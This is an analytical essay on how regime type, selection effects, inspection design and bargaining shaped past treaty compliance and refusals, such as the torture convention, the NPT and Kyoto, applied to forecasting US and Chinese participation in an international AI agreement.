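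Consistent with this, Chyzh, a political scientist then at the University of Iowa, found that the constraints that make a government's commitments credible may not be unique to democracies. Among autocracies, only "bossism", in which a single person dominates a ruling party, seemed to lack them. Bosses were also more likely than democracies to enter agreements.

China could belong in either category. It has a large ruling party with formal decision-making bodies, but Xi has faced no term limit since 2018, and the Party has expelled senior generals under him. A researcher who classed China as a single-party state would expect it to be a fairly reliable treaty partner, while one who classed Xi as a boss would expect China to join easily but its compliance to depend on him. The second description has become more accurate since 2018, so analysts should not assume that China is as reliable as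 older studies found single-party states to be.

### Why governments that torture joined the convention against torture

The UN Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, requires each party to make torture a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on its territory. Hathaway, a Yale law professor, reported in 2002 that countries that had joined went on to torture more than countries that had not. She cautioned that the treaty might not be the cause, since whatever led governments to join could also have led them to torture.

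*Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland 2008) examines why dictatorships ratify the UN Convention Against Torture, using data on 119 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. On one measure of torture, dictatorships with no reported torture never ratified. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8%.

Vreeland argues that legal opposition parties make a dictatorship more likely both to torture and to sign the convention. In a dictatorship that bans them, people are usually too frightened to resist, so the government seldom needs to torture anyone. Where some opposition is legal, more people test the limits and the police torture more of them. The parties also press for concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one for the government to make. Vreeland estimated that multiparty dictatorships signed at 2.1 to 2.9 times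 the rate of other dictatorships, depending on what else he controlled for. These estimates are imprecise, and for the higher one the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.25 and 6.6. Once he controlled for parties and other factors, torture no longer clearly predicted signing.

In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) doubt this account, because an opposition has little reason to demand a treaty that would not protect it. They propose that some dictators sign the convention because they intend to break it. Membership exposes leaders to prosecution abroad after they lose power; British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1998, for example. A leader who signs and keeps torturing therefore shows opponents that he intends to stay in power, and some of them give up.

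They tested this on 129 authoritarian leaders. By their estimates, leaders whose countries belonged to the convention lost office at about half the rate of otherwise similar leaders. When they excluded leaders who had inherited membership from a predecessor, the rate fell to a little over a third. The two authors warn against reading this as cause and effect. A leader who was already secure might simply have been more willing to sign, and one who lasts longer has more years in which to do it. (They also ran a year-by-year version of the test, which reduces the second problem.)

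Neither theory predicts China's behaviour well. No party may compete with the Communist Party for power, so by Vreeland's argument China would probably have stayed out, but it signed in 1986 and ratified in 1988. Vreeland did find that communist dictatorships signed at about 2.6 times the rate of other dictatorships, though this result was only marginally significant, and they were not clearly more likely to ratify.

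Of 122 dictatorships that Vreeland observed between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified the UN Convention against Torture, but only five accepted the optional articles that let its committee hear complaints from other states and from individuals. China accepted neither those articles nor the committee's power to open an inquiry. This matters for an AI agreement because an autocracy's willingness to ratify a ban is poor evidence that it will accept checks on its compliance.

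Many parties then broke the convention. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite an estimate that 83% of member states violate some part of it each year and that 42% do so systematically. Democracies have broken it too. The United States ratified it in 1994, and after 2001 the CIA tortured detainees in secret prisons abroad. Simmons, a political scientist, argued in a 2009 book that the convention reduced torture in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because campaigners there could use it against their governments. China is a stable autocracy with few independent campaigners, so other states could not rely on them to press the government to comply with an AI treaty.

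A government that tortures its own prisoners gains no military advantage over the other parties to the torture convention, and they seldom retaliate. Under an AI agreement, a government that secretly trained a forbidden model would gain on rivals that had stopped. Governments would therefore be more tempted to join and cheat, but the other parties would also have more reason to look for cheating and punish it.

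### The selection problem

A treaty's compliance rate does not show whether the treaty changed how states behave. Suppose ten states join a treaty and nine comply, a rate of 90%. If the same nine would have behaved that way without the treaty, it has changed nothing. If only five of them would have, it has changed the conduct of four.

Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders does not reliably show the treaty's effect. If nine out of ten members follow the rules and three out of ten outsiders do so voluntarily, the gap is 60 percentage points, but the outsiders may have stayed out because they wanted to break the rules. Researchers call this selection bias. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which healthy and sick people choose for themselves whether to take the drug, so the two groups would differ afterwards even if the drug did nothing.

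Her test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A state that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, and cannot formally withdraw the promise. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for states that had not.

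In a 2000 study, Simmons compared countries with similar economies and similar histories of restrictions, and estimated that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein objected that this comparison left out things nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She also noticed that states changed their behaviour before accepting the article. The share imposing restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before acceptance, from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged this, since it generally wanted countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the article.

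Von Stein's model estimates how much the unmeasured causes of joining and of compliance overlap. After correcting for this overlap, she found that signing the article made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the effect in the standard model to selection.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promise later, when breaking it becomes tempting. A state that reforms in order to qualify has arguably already responded to the treaty. They also found that von Stein's model includes a variable that equals one only for countries that have already joined. Because this variable predicts membership almost perfectly, the method cannot produce reliable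 estimates. When they removed the correction for selection and changed nothing else in her model, the estimated effect rose by only about four points. Most of the difference between her result and Simmons's original one came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

They then paired countries that had just accepted the article with similar ones that had not. The pairs matched closely on past restrictions, income, trade, democracy and several signs of commitment to open markets. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries that joined.

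| Comparison | How much less likely members were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| All members and non-members, with no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons in 2000, adjusting for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, also adjusting for unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, using matched pairs | 24 points in the year after joining |

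Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument, but their estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around their estimate of 24 points runs from 4 to 43, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. The treaty probably had an effect, though probably one much smaller than the raw gap of 50 points. They found no clear evidence that more democratic states were more likely to accept the article.

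The dispute matters less if the aim is only to predict whether a member will comply. If joining is difficult enough to put off states that plan to cheat, membership is good evidence of a state's intentions even if the treaty has no further effect. Von Stein thinks Article VIII worked this way. But such a treaty offers little protection once a government's reasons for joining disappear. The MIRI draft would also screen out few cheats, because a state could join without first giving up anything and would not have to register its chips until the agreement had entered into force.

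### What the arms-control record adds

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the most widely joined arms-control agreements, with about 190 parties. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021). Supporters argue that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and give states more to lose by cheating.

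Selection is a severe problem for studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) too, because most parties never tried to build a bomb. Nearly every state has joined, and the few that stayed out include India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted nuclear weapons. Researchers therefore have almost no ordinary non-members to compare with the members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty's effect, which reached differing results. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for selection by estimating how willing each state was to make treaty commitments in general. They still found that parties were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their correction depends on the assumption that a state's attitude to other treaties reveals its attitude to this one.

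Democracies seem to cheat less often. The IAEA's board has formally found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was a democracy at the time of its breach. But the board may have been more lenient with democracies. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000, and the board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. Also, only six of about 190 parties have been found in breach, so the great majority of autocracies never were.

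The worst known violation of an arms treaty was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States, by contrast, gave notice and left the missile-defence and intermediate-range missile treaties when it no longer wanted them. These cases suggest that an autocracy is more likely to break an arms treaty in secret and a democracy to leave it openly, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

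*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and found that agreements on trade and finance were the main exception. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Article VIII is a financial rule, so the effect that Simmons and Hopkins measured may be larger than the effect a security treaty would have.

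### What carries over to AI

The general lesson about selection applies fully to AI agreements. If China joined one while its companies could not obtain enough chips, several years of compliance would reveal little about what it would do once chips were plentiful. The same applies to an American president who joined because a recent accident had frightened voters. An analyst should ask what each government would do without the agreement and how likely that is to change.

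The numerical estimates apply poorly to an AI agreement. They are averages over a hundred or more states, most of them small, while an AI agreement depends on two, the United States and China. Each would also base its decisions partly on the other's, which violates the usual statistical assumption that observations are independent. If the United States left, China would probably leave too, whatever its form of government.

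The studies also measure decisions that governments largely control, such as whether to restrict payments or how to direct the police. Private companies, however, carry out most advanced AI training, so a state could break an AI agreement by failing to supervise a company, much as China failed for years to stop factories from making a banned gas. That kind of failure depends more on the regulator's competence and its access to data centres than on whether the country holds elections.

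The data on Article VIII record each country once a year, and a government that restricted payments could lift the restrictions a year later with limited harm. A violation of an AI agreement, by contrast, could take only hours, and nobody can reverse the creation of a superintelligence. A treaty that made violations 20 percentage points less likely would be a success in finance but might be far from sufficient for AI.

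### How far to adjust an estimate

China's regime type should barely change an estimate of whether it would join an AI treaty. Leeds's finding about pairs of one democracy and one autocracy lowers the estimate slightly, the work on single-party states raises it slightly, and China joined the torture convention although one theory suggested it would not. No study measures the effect for AI treaties, but an adjustment of more than about five percentage points in either direction would be hard to defend.

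Whether China would comply depends on the obligation. Where meters and resident inspectors can check compliance, the evidence gives little reason to expect China to comply less than a democracy would. For obligations that outsiders cannot check, such as a halt to secret military projects, the Soviet germ-weapons programme justifies a larger reduction in the estimated chance that China would comply, perhaps ten percentage points or more. Part of that reduction should also apply to the United States, because the CIA's prisons were secret too.

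For the United States, an analyst should estimate each presidency separately rather than use a single figure for "democracies". *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) returns to Article VIII and finds that compliance changes when a country's executive shifts to the left or right. However, *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, which compares the United States and Japan, argues that domestic constraints can keep leaders faithful to an agreement even when international circumstances do not compel them, and that domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor those leaders.

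An election can greatly change the chance that the United States keeps an agreement. As an invented example, suppose that the president who joins has a 95% chance of keeping it until the end of the term. The next president is equally likely to be a supporter, with a 95% chance of keeping it, or an opponent, with a 40% chance. The probability that the United States is still complying at the end of the next president's term is 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40), or about 64%. If a statute raised the opponent's chance from 40% to 70%, the total would rise to about 78%. That increase is larger than any change the evidence on regime type could justify in the estimated chance that either country joins.

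The same calculation applies to China, but the dates are less certain. Xi was 73 in late 2026 and had no fixed date for leaving office. If China's compliance with an agreement depends on his personal authority, the estimate should include the chance that his successor would abandon the agreement, just as the estimate for the United States should include the next president's intentions.

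## Why governments decline to sign, and how past refusals ended

Governments that stay out of a treaty usually give several reasons, and the one they stress in public may not be the deciding one. Analysts can test the reasons because each implies different behaviour. A government that objects to unequal rules should become more willing to sign when offered equal ones, whereas a government that wants something in return for signing should keep raising objections until it gets it.

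| Reason for refusing | Evidence that would reveal it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The bargain is unequal | The state has joined intrusive treaties with the same rules for everyone | It also refuses equal terms |
| The text would bind it against its will | It attacks the clauses on entry into force, amendment or sanctions, and would let others go ahead without it | It had refused before those clauses appeared |
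| Inspections would reveal too much | It blocks visits to particular sites and accepts them elsewhere | It also rejects methods that reveal less |
| It wants a better price | Joining would cost it little, its officials contradict each other, and it raises unrelated requests | It turns down a generous offer |
| It does not believe in the danger | Its confidential assessments and its budgets treat the risk as small | It pays for costly protection at home |
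| It leads and wants to keep its lead | It opposes limits only where it is ahead | It offers to stop first |
| It fears being frozen in second place | It speeds up its own programme during the talks | It accepts a limit while still behind |

### An unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. It lets a state keep nuclear weapons if it had exploded one before 1 January 1967, and requires every other party to do without them and accept inspections. France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could have joined and kept their weapons, but they stayed out. China called the treaty a plot by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly. France said it would not sign but would behave as if it had.

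France and China stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades with few consequences. Then the Cold War ended, and in 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret bomb programme. Western governments began to treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a much more urgent problem and became less willing to excuse large powers that stayed outside the treaty. France announced in June 1991 that it would join. China did the same in August, when its leaders wanted to end the isolation that had followed the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. Both joined in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, with no change to its text.

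India made the same complaint about inequality, but it first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to join the treaty without giving up its weapons. When India tested again in 1998, the United States and several other countries imposed sanctions, but the United States lifted most of its own within about three years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had set up in response to India's first test, exempted India from its ban on selling reactors and fuel to states without full inspections. India put its civil reactors under inspection and kept its military ones closed to inspectors. It now has much of what membership would have brought, and has little reason to reconsider after 58 years outside the treaty.

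India's record only partly supports its stated reason. It accepted the equal rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention but rejected equal terms with Pakistan. The United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996) reports that Pakistan's ambassador complained in August 1996 that his country had proposed a nuclear-free zone in South Asia and mutual inspections, and that India had replied that it would accept only global measures. India had a fair reason to refuse, since a regional deal would have left out China, with which it had fought a war in 1962.

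The MIRI draft would give China a privileged position, as the NPT did, with a permanent veto and permission to keep running its existing models. The NPT shows that such a position does not guarantee a quick signature. A government can stay out for decades if it sees the treaty as its rivals' project and nobody penalizes it for refusing.

### A text that seems to bind a state against its will

India had different reasons for refusing to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and for later trying to stop it altogether. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that India could not accept the draft. *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (United Nations, 1996) records her objections that the draft contained no serious commitment to disarmament and that India would not accept limits on its own capability while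 other countries refused to eliminate their nuclear weapons. She also warned that India would reject any wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join.

Eight days later the chairman proposed such wording. The new clause listed 44 states, all with nuclear reactors and India among them, that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test.

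The clause could not legally bind India, and it gave India a veto over the whole treaty. But it also meant that the world would blame India if the treaty failed. It provided for a conference after three years to discuss how to speed up ratification, which Indian officials feared could lead to sanctions. In August, Ghose said that denying a sovereign country its right of voluntary consent was unprecedented. India then used the Conference's consensus rule to block the text.

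Other governments disputed India's right to block the treaty. The Australian ambassador, Richard Butler, said that India had an absolute right to disagree with it but had gone beyond that right by stopping everyone else (United Nations, 1996). Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which could adopt it without consensus. India's ambassador there, Prakash Shah, promised to work against the resolution (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

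The American negotiator of the nuclear test ban treaty called India insincere and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1996). He was largely right about India's refusal to sign. American satellites had spotted preparations for an Indian test in December 1995, and India carried out five nuclear explosions in May 1998. India also objected on sovereignty grounds to the clause that made its ratification a condition of the treaty taking effect. That objection cannot explain the refusal, which India announced before the clause existed, but it explains India's veto better. In June 1996 India seemed ready to stand aside while others went ahead, and the clause gave it a reason to obstruct them.

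India nearly ended its refusal to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after its 1998 nuclear tests. That September, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the UN General Assembly that India was prepared to conclude its talks on the treaty so that entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. Then the US Senate rejected the treaty, and the pressure on India faded.

On the day of Ghose's June statement, Mexico's ambassador passed on a warning from campaign groups that a single state could hold up the treaty for reasons unrelated to nuclear testing. Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant explains that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on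 the same footing as the United States.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, with fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Some of that restraint predates the treaty, since the United States and Russia had stopped testing before it opened for signature. An AI agreement would gain less from this kind of informal restraint, because it could not survive even one failure.

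### Inspections that reveal too much

A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, or it may be protecting information that would help an enemy attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the second concern is the main obstacle to arms control. If states feared only cheating, they could let each other inspect everything. They usually don't, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

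Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches it and can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. In each period, secret arming costs the first state an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. The deal therefore breaks down with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), since a successful weapon soon becomes visible too. Let S be the value that the deal creates and the cheat would forfeit, and G the advantage of getting the weapon over being caught and punished. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the first state will comply if

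[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that arming costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success in each period, the weapon is worth 100, and the deal is worth 20. The temptation to cheat is 0.10 × 100 − 2, or 8. If the other state detects 20% of failed attempts, cheating has a 28% chance of ending the deal and the expected loss is only 5.6, so the first state cheats. The detection rate has to reach one third before the loss equals the temptation. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

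An agreement can also fail because inspectors see too much. The more they see, the better the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If that point comes at a detection rate of 50%, any rate between the 33% minimum and 50% will support an agreement. If it comes at 25%, no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, even though both would be better off with a deal.

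The model predicts that states will make agreements without inspections if spies and satellites can see enough to check compliance. If they can't, it predicts that states will agree to inspections only if these reveal little else. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s because nobody could hide one under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how few military supplies it had.

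Other states can badly misread a refusal, as happened with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Most of the visits Iraq blocked were to presidential palaces and to the office that both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he still had weapons, and the refusal ended with the invasion of 2003.

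For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union treated foreign inspectors on its territory as spies, but it still reached arms control agreements with the United States. In talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, it offered at most three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, a ban each side could check from outside the other's territory. Negotiations on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the improvement in satellites between those dates.

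Medium-range missiles were harder to monitor because they sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. When talks began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and at any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, saying that the United States would use them to study Soviet weapons. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar.

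In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let foreign governments inspect military exercises on its soil with no right to refuse. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. It provided for inspections at declared sites and a permanent inspection post outside one missile factory in each country, replacing the demand for access everywhere. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

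Besides the design of the inspections, the Soviet view of them had changed. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so the same visits now looked embarrassing rather than dangerous. This is a weak point in Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. If every reversal can count as a new assessment of the risk, the theory becomes hard to disprove. The change in inspection methods is better evidence for it, because the United States made that change too, without a new leader.

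Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a state more if it controls its press and keeps sensitive work in military facilities, because the same visit reveals more that outsiders did not already know. China could therefore object more strongly than the United States to identical inspections without intending to cheat more.

AI is also hard to inspect. Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres and classified research programmes, though he thinks governments could later reverse such refusals. Inspectors who read a company's training code might take home the methods the agreement is meant to contain.

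Some methods reveal much less. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly internally but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join others in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and hardware, but not the code. This is the nearest equivalent to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. But Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, so a government that refuses inspectors in 2026 cannot yet choose the less revealing alternative.

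### Holding out for a better price

Russia signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in March 1999 and took more than five years to ratify it. The protocol needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including from developed countries that together produced at least 55% of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36.1% of those emissions and Russia 17.4%.

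While the United States was expected to join, no single country could block the protocol. Without the United States, the other countries had 63.9% of the counted emissions, and without Russia they had 82.6%, both above the 55% required for entry into force. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. After that, any country with more than 8.9% could block it alone. Only Russia was large enough, since Japan, the next largest, had 8.5%. Russia had 17.4%, and without it the remaining countries would have had only 46.5%. The UN's climate secretariat, UNFCCC, also concluded that the protocol could enter into force only if Russia took part.

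Joining the Kyoto Protocol would have cost Russia almost nothing, because its target was its 1990 emissions level and its emissions fell by about 30% between 1990 and 2000 as Soviet industry collapsed. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, ask why it waited so long to ratify. Russia could sell its spare allowances, and estimates in 2001 put the possible income at between $4 billion and $35 billion a year. The American exit removed the largest potential buyer, and a 2004 estimate was only $150 million to $2 billion. The exit also made Russia's ratification far more valuable to Europe.

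Russia's behaviour over the Kyoto Protocol was consistent with waiting for an offer. The prime minister announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify, but a year later President Vladimir Putin joked that a warmer climate would save Russians money on fur coats. Putin also let the debate continue while his economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol. Illarionov predicted that it would stifle economic growth, although most economists who examined his model disagreed.

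The EU was also negotiating Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and had insisted that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels. In May 2004 the EU dropped that demand and supported Russian membership. Putin denied any formal exchange but said Europe's flexibility would help, and promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. The lower house approved the protocol in October by 334 votes to 73 (PBS NewsHour, *Russian Duma Approves Kyoto Protocol*, 2004). The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

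Henry and Sundstrom conclude that trade and Russia's image in Europe mattered more than anything in the protocol itself. Their evidence includes interviews with officials and campaigners, who had no direct knowledge of how Putin decided, but the timing supports their conclusion. So does the behaviour of the ministries, which had been divided for years and became almost unanimous once Putin announced his decision.

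Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in return for European concessions, but showed little enthusiasm for it afterward. It was the last developed country in the protocol to deliver a full inventory of its emissions, in early 2007, and it refused to take on a new target when the first one expired in 2012. A state that joins in exchange for a benefit may do only what is required to get that benefit. Russia's reluctance did limited harm under Kyoto because its emissions were already below its target. An AI agreement needs active enforcement from the start, so a reluctant party would be a much greater problem.

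### Disbelief in the danger

Some governments refuse because they think the problem is exaggerated. Yuri Izrael, a leading Russian climatologist, doubted that human emissions were an important cause of global warming and asked Putin to withdraw Russia's signature from the Kyoto Protocol. More than 250 members of the Russian Academy of Sciences signed a petition in favour of ratification. Izrael had not changed his mind when Russia ratified, but joining cost Russia so little that Putin did not need to settle the argument.

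Whether governments believe the evidence of harm matters more when a treaty is expensive. In the mid-1980s Britain and France led European resistance to deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. British officials said the science was too uncertain, and the British company ICI was a major producer of CFCs. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, but its cause remained in dispute. The European governments accepted a 50% cut in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 and resisted anything stronger.

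In March 1988 an international scientific review found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere and linked the Antarctic loss to CFCs. Within days, the American manufacturer DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Britain changed its position later that year, and in March 1989, almost four years after the first report from Antarctica, the European governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century. Chemical companies were by then developing substitutes they could sell, so the evidence was not the only cause. Britain had also never refused to join the protocol, only to accept strong terms.

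Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects belief to have a similar effect on AI, because governments convinced of a large danger will worry less about sovereignty and accept more checks. His example is nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at no less than one in three, and within a decade most states had agreed to unprecedented inspections under the NPT. The example only partly supports his argument, because the states with nuclear weapons, which had the most direct experience of the danger, exempted themselves from those inspections.

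Finke assumes that the governments signing an AI agreement would regard the danger as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. He points out that prominent AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement making that comparison. The assumption is reasonable for his purpose of working out how an agreement should end once states have joined it. However, it cannot help predict whether they will join, because scientists' signatures are poor evidence of what a president or a party leader believes.

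It also matters which part of the danger a government doubts. A government that thinks AI will never be very powerful has little to lose by signing, though it may not bother. The strongest reason to refuse belongs to a government that thinks AI will be extremely powerful and that its own engineers can control it. Seeing impressive new abilities could make such a government more determined to race. Evidence that developers had lost control of a system would be more likely to change its mind. Instruments could measure the ozone hole caused by CFCs years before most of the harm, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would give a comparable warning.

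### Keeping a lead, or being frozen in second place

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control nuclear technology everywhere, and offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory first and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make them. It proposed instead that everyone destroy their bombs at the start. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

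The test ban produced the same pattern among the smaller nuclear powers. France and China signed once they had finished testing, while India, which had tested only once, refused. France carried out its last test in January 1996 and China in July, and both signed the treaty on the day it opened in September. The United Nations' *Test-Ban Shorn of Disarmament Context Will Perpetuate Nuclear Weapon Reliance* (1996) reports that India's foreign secretary complained in March that a ban separate from disarmament would serve countries that had already completed extensive testing.

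Countries that lead in a technology have a reason to refuse limits on it, because limits could end their lead. In 1970 the United States had already tested missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets, and the Soviet Union had not. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but with on-site inspections that it knew the Soviet Union opposed. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it gain the knowledge it lacked. Each proposal protected the position of the country that made it, and the arms limits agreed in 1972 did not cover the technology. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and soon deployed it on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side of the talks, said he wished he had thought through the consequences. The two countries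 agreed in 1993 to remove such warheads from land-based missiles, but that treaty never entered into force.

A government that wants to keep its lead may still sign a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability among negotiators' aims, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's work on the 1972 missile-defence treaty. Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from challengers. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government determined to stay ahead should prefer to do so cheaply, by agreement. A leading state will therefore like a treaty that preserves the gap, but the states behind it will dislike that treaty for the same reason.

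A calculation with invented values shows how this interacts with belief in the danger. Suppose each government scores winning an AI race at +100, losing it at −100, and a superintelligence escaping control at −1,000. An agreement would preserve today's ranking, which is worth +20 to the leader and −20 to the follower. The leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if AI stays under control, so in that case the race is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 to it. If the chance of losing control is r, the race is worth 60(1 − r) − 1,000r. This exceeds the 20 from signing only when r is below about 3.8%, so a leader that thinks the risk is higher should sign.

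A follower that agrees it has only a 20% chance of winning should sign however small it thinks the danger is, because second place in an agreement (−20) is better than probable defeat (−60). But a follower that gives itself a 55% chance values a controllable race at +10, and it should refuse unless it puts the danger above about 3%. The fear of being frozen in second place therefore keeps a state out only if it expects to overtake the leader. In this example, the two governments' estimates of their own chances add up to 135%, so at least one estimate is too high, but both governments would refuse if they thought the danger was small. The exact thresholds depend on the invented scores, and no government decides by a calculation like this.

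Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead that short can be a reason to sign a treaty or to refuse. The American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted several years and still disappeared, so a government that expects its AI lead to disappear too would give up little by agreeing to a cap now. But if it expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently, it may think seven months is enough to win and refuse to sign.

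### Which refusals ended, and what changed

| Refusal | How long it lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, ratifying the Kyoto Protocol | 3½ years after the American exit | The EU made concessions on trade |
| Britain, deep cuts in CFCs | Almost 4 years after the first report from Antarctica | Evidence improved and companies had substitutes |
| China and France, the NPT | 24 years | Staying out became politically costly |
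| Soviet Union, limits while behind | 26 years, to 1972 | It caught up |
| Soviet Union, inspections on its territory | About 40 years, to 1986 | A new leader saw less risk in them |
| India, the test ban | 30 years and continuing | It tested in 1998 but has still not signed |
| India, the NPT | 58 years and continuing | It gained nuclear trade without joining |

The shortest refusals ended when joining no longer required a government to give up anything it considered vital. Russia had spare emissions allowances, and British industry had new products to sell. China and France could keep their nuclear weapons under the NPT, but for two decades nobody gave them a strong reason to join sooner. India would have to surrender its weapons to join, and neither sanctions nor argument has persuaded it to do so.

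Changing a treaty's text helped less often than negotiators might hope. China, France and Russia all joined treaties they had earlier refused, although the wording had not changed. The 1987 missile treaty is the clearest case in which a better design helped, but the leadership in Moscow had changed first. Redrafting can also make matters worse, as it did with India in 1996.

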